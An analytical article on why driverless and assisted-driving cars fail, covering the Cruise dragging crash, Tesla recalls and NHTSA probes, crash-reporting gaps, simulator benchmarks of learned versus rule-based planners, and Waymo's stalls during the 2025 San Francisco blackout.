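A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. It stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

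Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. This led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The sensors had briefly detected the woman's legs after the impact, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

Pulling over was part of the car's designed response to a crash, and it is often sensible. It was disastrous here because the software had recorded the wrong type of collision and no longer had any record of a person who had been directly in front of the car moments earlier. A record that still included her would have been a reason to keep the car stopped.

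A rule to stay still after any collision that might involve a person could have protected her even with poor tracking, because the car wouldn't have needed to locate her. Cruise took roughly this approach in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would remain stationary in a similar crash.

The crash resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also discarded information about a person when it was most needed. Both systems had explicit state estimates, but that didn't ensure they kept the right information for long enough.

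### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because an early version of Full Self-Driving could roll through stop signs. Its recall report listed the conditions, and the car would do this only if all of them were true:

- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an intersection where every road had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
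- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

This behaviour almost certainly came from a written rule. The limit of 5.6 mph is about 9 km/h, the kind of threshold an engineer types into code, and a network that had learned the habit from human drivers wouldn't have a complete list of exceptions. The rule worked as Tesla intended, but the behaviour was illegal. Tesla could therefore remove it by switching off the function.

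The rule still depended on a scene record. Detectors had to find the pedestrians, and the software had to assess whether visibility along each road was sufficient. The condition that no cyclists were detected might have been met even when a cyclist was hidden behind a van.

Tesla later switched to software that learns from human driving. Because people roll through stop signs, the software could start doing so again without anyone deciding to allow it. Tesla would then have no single setting to turn off.

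### NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla's learned system

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. According to BGR, it is based on 58 incident reports. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and focuses on cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

The reports contain nothing like the seven conditions from 2022. Some drivers said the car failed to stop at a red light, or stopped and then drove on before the light changed. Others said the car's screen showed the wrong colour. A wrong colour on the screen suggests a perception error, but Tesla's network can produce readable outputs that may play no part in its driving. When the car stops correctly and then moves off, the network may be responding to the light for another lane or to a neighbouring car that has started to move. Responding to the neighbouring car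 would be a form of causal confusion, like braking in response to the dashboard light.

NHTSA found that several of the incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since taken action there. Repeated failures at one place suggest that something about the site causes the software to fail, perhaps the position of the signals or an error in the map data. Engineers could test this in a simulator by changing only the signal positions or only the map data.

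In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect that its cameras are impaired and respond appropriately. An engineer could write a rule that slows the car when visibility falls below a limit, or a network could learn to do the same, but either would need a reliable measure of how well the cameras can see.

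The driver's role makes all of these cases harder to interpret. Full Self-Driving in a customer's car is a Level 2 system, so NHTSA also has to consider whether the driver had enough warning to step in.

### What crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or driver assistance. The Austin report is typical. It gives the car's speed, the weather, the type of road, any injuries, and whether airbags inflated or either car needed towing. It identifies the software only as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" and states that the car was inside its operational design domain. The company adds a short narrative, but the form has no field for when the software first detected the other car or what it forecast that car would do.

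That information would be important for understanding a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. The case resembles the example of the cyclist behind a van. To judge the software, investigators need to know whether the car had detected the child before the SUV blocked its view, and whether it had already slowed in case someone emerged.

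Company reports can also omit important facts. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash didn't mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Tesla routinely asks NHTSA to withhold its narratives as confidential, so the public often sees the form without the narrative.

Even the entry for who was driving has to be read carefully. Waymo reported to the California DMV that an oncoming SUV hit one of its cars stopped at a red light. The test driver had switched to manual mode immediately before the impact, so the report states that the automated system was not engaged. A count of only the crashes in which the system was engaged at impact would omit this one. NHTSA avoids the problem by including crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

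### Disengagement reports and their labels

California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to file an annual report with the DMV listing every disengagement, meaning each time the software handed over control or the test driver took it. For each one, companies gave the date, the type of road, who initiated it and a short description of the cause. They also reported how many miles they had driven.

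Journalists often used these figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The rankings were unreliable because a company could improve its score by testing on quiet roads or by telling drivers to intervene less often. The reports also covered only testing, so they left out commercial driverless services. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles for several years because it classed its system as driver assistance.

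The descriptions of causes are more relevant to architecture. Waymo's categories, for example, included a perception discrepancy, an incorrect prediction of other road users' behaviour, and an unwanted manoeuvre. These labels make sense only if the software has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and an engineer can find which one failed.

Even in a modular system, the label given to an error can be arbitrary. An engineer could reasonably have reported the Uber software's trouble with Herzberg's changing classifications as either a perception error or a prediction error. The label may depend on which team fixed the problem.

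An end-to-end network without readable outputs doesn't produce a prediction that anyone can check. If the car drove as if a pedestrian would stop, an engineer may label the failure a prediction error, but that is an interpretation of the car's behaviour, and the network may have made no forecast at all. A table of causes that includes such labels can therefore make a learned system look modular. To support the label, the engineer would need to use a probe and edit the network's activity, as in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues.

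California's April 2026 rule changes replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving, and require companies to report hard braking and vehicles that become stuck on the road. These events are easier to compare between companies because a hard stop or a blocked lane means the same thing whatever software is in the car, but they provide less information about what went wrong inside the system. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which adds another record of the car's behaviour but not of its cause.

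## Whether architecture predicts failure in novel conditions

Because crash records so rarely explain the software, an outsider might try working forwards, from a car's design to the failures it is likely to produce. The argument for doing this has three steps:

1. A car's architecture limits what its software can represent and how long it can remember it.
2. Unfamiliar conditions defeat different kinds of representation in different ways.
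3. Someone who knows the architecture can therefore narrow down how the car is likely to fail.

Architecture limits what the software can do, but it doesn't determine what the software learns within those limits. Autoware's tracker, by default, stops tracking a hidden cyclist after a second, however many miles the car drives. The taxi networks were all of the same type, yet one learned a good map of Manhattan and another a poor one because they trained on different routes.

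The conclusion concerns how a car could fail, not how often, so a car that fails exactly as predicted could do so only once in a billion miles.

### What each design should get wrong

Written rules cover the situations engineers thought of. Any other situation is either misclassified or triggers a default response, usually stopping. The expected failures of a rule-based car are therefore errors caused by a missing category and unnecessary stops.

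An end-to-end network trained by imitation has no such default. It produces a path for every input, however strange, and training makes that path resemble what people did in similar-looking scenes. It should therefore typically fail by committing to a learned maneuver that is wrong for the situation.

A car with an onboard world model, meaning a model that predicts the results of the car's possible actions, chooses the path with the best predicted future. In unfamiliar conditions, the car may act on a prediction that looks realistic but is false.

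In a hybrid system, two components may respond differently to the same strange scene. The car might hesitate, switch back and forth, or follow the component that is wrong.

### Five ways to be unfamiliar

"Novel" covers several different problems, and a design that copes with one may not cope with another.

- An unknown object, such as a crocodile on the road, tests whether the software needs to recognise something before avoiding it.
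- Familiar parts can appear in a new arrangement, such as ordinary vans parked across every lane. This should be hardest for a network that has learned what usually goes with what.
- A signal can change its meaning. A green light no longer means "go" when a police officer is holding back the traffic.
- Glare, fog or dirt can degrade the sensors, which should hurt every design.
- One event can affect many cars at once. Each car might handle its own junction tolerably while the fleet blocks the city, and a test with one automated car would never reveal it.

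### Learned drivers on altered routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the most direct test of learned drivers. It tested them in closed loop in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each of 100 short routes had two versions in the same place with the same traffic. One version contained a standard CARLA situation, and the other changed one aspect of it. Seven learned drivers lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate on the altered routes. The table shows the four strongest and a rule-based driver.

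| Driver | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (written rules) | Exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based driver in the last row specifically to solve the new situations. Its strong result shows that the routes were passable, but it isn't evidence of how written rules perform in situations their engineers never considered.

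The learned drivers' mistakes fit the prediction well. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score (driving quality and success, out of 100) fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. Both seem to have learned to change lanes in response to a familiar marker, largely regardless of whether something was blocking the lane.

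In another situation, vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one such scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed and crashed. When a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, the scores of all four drivers fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph.

The drop in the combined score depended heavily on the type of novelty. The score fell by an average of 54% when a route required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar and by 7% when it had to slow down for something unfamiliar. The drivers handled deer and zebras, whose legs resemble a pedestrian's, fairly well, and pigs and crocodiles worse. They handled objects beside the road best, though PlanT swerved for a mailbox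 on the centre line that wasn't in its way.

PlanT receives a list of objects from the simulator, so it isn't an end-to-end network, yet it had the same kind of misplaced habits as the camera-based drivers. Those habits probably come more from learning by demonstration than from connecting the sensors directly to the steering. Knowing how PlanT was trained would have allowed a better prediction than knowing only its architecture.

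Ordinary closed-loop scores are a poor guide to these failures. PlanT had scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive and TransFuser++ 84.2, but TransFuser++ did slightly better on the altered routes. *OccWAM* (2026) presents a driver that generates its own path and the future occupied space together. It reports a Bench2Drive score of 90.45 and a success rate of 77.3%, compared with 89.42 and 74.1% for the best rival without a world model. This advantage on standard routes is small and, given PlanT's results, may be a poor guide to performance on altered ones.

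### Rule-based planners and the blocked lane

Rule-based planners tend to fail in less noticeable ways. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark made by adding obstacles, crashed cars, jaywalkers and new destinations to 80 nuPlan scenes. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary scenes and 42 on these.

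Thirty of the scenes required a lane change. In these, PDM-Closed never hit anything or left the road, but it never reached the required lane. Two of the learned planners collided in more than half of these scenes. At accident sites, PDM-Closed stopped behind the crashed cars and stayed there, so it scored 0. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes the same behaviour at construction sites, which a hybrid planner was able to pass.

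This is the predicted needless stop, but one of the learned planners, GC-PGP, also often stopped and got stuck.

The cause was PDM-Closed's fixed set of paths along its original lane, not its use of written rules in general. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule-based planner, RAD, that can change lanes, recalculates its possible routes at every step and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. RAD scored 72 on interPlan. The paper's learned planner, which uses a language model, scored 40, and a combination of the two scored 74.

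So most of the gap between 42 and 72 came from abilities that an engineer could add once someone had noticed they were missing. Ghosh and colleagues could study interPlan before designing RAD, so the result tests how well engineers can repair rules rather than how well rules work in conditions their designers didn't anticipate. RAD also draws on a library of paths that human drivers took, so it isn't purely rule-based.

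Hallgarten and colleagues also tested a hybrid. Once a second, a language model chose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or waiting, and PDM-Closed worked out the exact path. The best version scored 53. It often switched between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck behind the obstacle, as the prediction for hybrids describes. But the switching came from the language model, not from a conflict between the two components, so this result supports the prediction only weakly.

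### Who counts as unfamiliar traffic?

Novel conditions can include unfamiliar traffic behavior as well as unfamiliar objects. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the most important of nuPlan's rule-driven cars with ones controlled by a network that had learned to drive more like people, then repeated the closed-loop tests on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Type | With rule-based traffic | With human-like traffic |
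|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 75 | 67 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Written | 62 | 57 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 69 | 76 |

The rule-based planners performed worse, while the stronger learned ones performed better. PDM-Closed forecasts that other drivers will keep a constant speed and direction, which is less accurate when they nudge, yield and change lanes. The learned planners were trained on human driving, so the old robotic traffic was probably the unfamiliar condition for them.

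The network that controls the traffic is a diffusion model, as is Diffusion Planner, which might have given that planner an advantage. But PlanTF, which isn't a diffusion model, gained even more. This is some of the best evidence that a planner's design affects which conditions are difficult for it. On easier, randomly chosen scenes, the effect on PDM-Closed was only about 1 point.

### Forecasts without crashes

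*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) used 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions to test whether models trained on uneventful driving can forecast a crash. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, received the car's path and an image taken half a second to two seconds before impact, then generated what came next. They often generated a safe ending instead of the crash. *StressDream* (2026) shows a similar model making the other vehicle disappear from the scene.

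The researchers who ran the dashcam test then trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident footage, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. It predicted collisions more faithfully while keeping false alarms fairly low. In 200 NAVSIM scenes with two proposed paths, only one of them acceptable, it chose the acceptable path more often than Vista did.

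These results support the predicted mechanism, but they come from laboratory video generators, not from software that Waymo or Tesla is known to use on the road. The remedy was also mainly to change the training data and training objective, so two cars with the same kind of onboard world model could differ greatly in how often they failed to predict a crash.

### New places and darker images

By November 2026, the best planners scored very highly on NAVSIM, which is not a full closed-loop test. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports 94.66 out of 100. But *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

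They divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from separate areas. Then they compared the original and retrained versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had never trained in those areas. A simple network that received only the car's own motion scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, which had the largest drop, the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

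Some of the original networks drew roads outside their cameras' view because they had memorised the location. They had no high-definition map, but they had learned a rough one through training. Such memorisation helps until the road changes. DrivoR, which has no explicit map output, also lost 3.4 points.

In a separate test, Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data. Two planners lost about 11 points there and less than 1 point in the other cities. An earlier study had found no such drop for DrivoR, but it used partly artificial images, and Poh and colleagues didn't test whether the drop they found also occurs with such images.

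*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an open-loop test of six published driving networks on real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. The researchers erased the pedestrian in one version and darkened the image to imitate night in another.

For every network, darkening the image changed the planned path more, on average, than erasing the pedestrian did. Among 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person, restoring the pedestrian produced real avoidance in 15 (1.9%). The test covered only the next 2.5 seconds of a plan made at one moment, so a car that replans continually might still brake in time.

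All six networks had this weakness, both the planners that build an overhead view of the scene and those based on language models, so knowing which design a network used would not have helped much in predicting it. Their rankings on NAVSIM or nuScenes, another standard set of recordings, were also poor predictors of how they would behave near pedestrians at a new site.

### The San Francisco blackout

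On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped in the street or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

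Waymo's software already had a rule for dark traffic signals. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was the safest. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion.

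A few invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one question a minute. If the cars send 15 questions a minute, the workers can keep up. If the cars send 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute:

backlog = (30 − 20) × minutes

After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new question will take 15 minutes to reach a worker. Each waiting car may also block others, which then send their own questions.

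Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, that the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account rules out a complete loss of communication and suggests a problem with the request queue, but leaves open whether the cars also rejected advice. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and pointed out that such a jam may be hard to clear with an approach that treats each car as independent.

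A passenger quoted by The Drive gave another explanation, saying that so many people were crossing at the dark junctions that the car seemed unable to work out how to proceed. That could have happened alongside the backlog, since a crowded crossing is a natural reason for a car to request help.

Someone who assumed the cars followed written rules would have correctly predicted that they would stop, but would have been wrong about the reason, because the rule for dark signals existed and usually worked. Someone who assumed the cars imitated human drivers would have expected them to drive through the junction as if the lights were green, or to follow the car in front, but the reports describe the opposite. A world model might have kept a car waiting by forecasting that pedestrians would continue to cross, but that forecast could well have been correct.

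The hybrid prediction comes closest, because one part of the system had a usable answer but the car waited while another part required confirmation. Even so, the jam depended on how many cars requested confirmation at once and how many people could respond. Fortune (2025) noted in another article that automated cars generally stop in uncertain situations. Someone who knew that and roughly how many remote workers Waymo had per car could have foreseen the problem without knowing whether a neural network or a written rule controlled the car.

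Consistent with this reading, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts to fix the problem, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example above, halving the number of questions would remove the backlog without changing the design of the driving network.

### The predictions against the record

The table compares the four predictions with failures for which there is at least some public explanation.

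| Failure | Closest prediction | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe | Written rules: missing category | Well, because the software had no stable category for a person pushing a bicycle across the road |
| Cruise dragging crash | Written rules: missing category | Partly, because the software chose the wrong type of collision but then moved instead of stopping |
| Waymo and school buses | World model or hybrid | Partly, because a false traffic forecast overrode a correct stop |
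| Waymo on a flooded road | None in particular | Poorly, because a cost function or a learned habit could both explain it |
| Waymo in closed lanes | Hybrid: conflict between priorities | Partly, because poor recognition may have mattered more |
| Waymo and the hidden officer | None of the four | Poorly, because the car may simply have forgotten the command |
| Teslas running red lights | Imitation: misplaced habit | Plausibly, but nobody has published the cause |
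| Teslas in glare and fog | None in particular | Poorly, because bad images can defeat any design |
| San Francisco blackout | Hybrid: conflict between components | Partly, because the number of remote workers mattered as well |

Only the Tempe crash clearly fits what the architecture would predict, and the NTSB had the software's records to explain it. The other cases are too easy to match, because anyone filling in such a table already knows what happened. "Conflict between components" is also vague enough to fit almost any bad decision by a complicated system.

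Several of these conditions weren't very novel either. School buses, roadworks and police officers are rare on any one trip but familiar to engineers who work on automated cars. A fairer test would be to predict the failures of each company's cars from their architecture before the next incidents, then compare those predictions with ones based only on the cars' sensors and where they operate.

### Does training matter more than design?

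Waymo's research data suggest that architecture often predicts failure in novel conditions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recordings of rare events, such as animals or furniture on the road, that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. In its open-loop test, human raters score three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and the software earns a high score by planning a path close to one they rated highly. A path unlike any of the three still gets a 4.

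A small image network scored 7.54, and two diffusion planners scored 7.72 and 7.78. Three drivers built on the same family of language models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, a spread almost as large as the spread across all six systems. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences among these three to training data, the style of the written explanations used in training, and reinforcement learning.

Scores have risen only slightly since. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.08 in May, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reached 8.135 in October with a system based on Alpamayo 1.5. A smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on a subset that people chose as especially challenging.

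Tests in new cities support the same conclusion. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) briefly trained a planner further on data from Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. In an open-loop test, its average sideways error in Singapore fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, although it had received no data from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) substantially improved driving policies by letting them practise on a new city's map, without recordings of people driving there.

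Maps and operating limits can also make a new city much less novel. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had. Atlanta's roads are different from those in Waymo's other cities, but the results are similar. These are the company's own figures, and they count crashes, so they would hardly change if hundreds of cars got stuck at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

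Better sensors seem to help less than one might expect. Because of learned habits, PlanT drove into blocked roads even though it received the exact position of every object, and TransFuser++ failed to avoid obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data.

Training and operating limits probably influence how often a car fails more than its design does, but the design has some influence on how it fails. PDM-Closed waited behind the crashed cars, while several learned planners drove off the road or into other traffic. A passenger would notice the difference even if the planners earned the same score.

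### When one failure fits several designs

It is easier to predict how a car will fail from its design than to work out its design from one failure. Suppose needless stops make up 60% of the failures of rule-based cars, 40% of those of hybrids and 20% of those of imitation networks. If the three designs are equally common and fail equally often, a car that stops for no reason has a 50% chance of being rule-based, a 33% chance of being a hybrid and a 17% chance of being an imitation network, so one stop is weak evidence of the design. Someone who knows that a car is rule-based can expect 60% of its failures to be needless stops, compared with an average of 40% across the three designs. That would help a city plan for stuck robotaxis, although the other 40% of failures would be of other kinds.

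Hybrid systems are a bigger problem for the argument that architecture predicts failure, because nearly every autonomous vehicle on the road uses one. Waymo's software and the Mercedes CLA, with its two driving systems, are both hybrids, but the label is almost no help in predicting how either will behave.

Failures are easier to predict from more specific facts, such as how long the software keeps tracking a person who is hidden from view, which component takes priority when two conflict, and what the car does when the software can't choose an action. On interPlan, anyone who knew that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes could have predicted that it would miss its lane in all 30 scenes that required a change. The same prediction would have been wrong for RAD, which is also rule-based.
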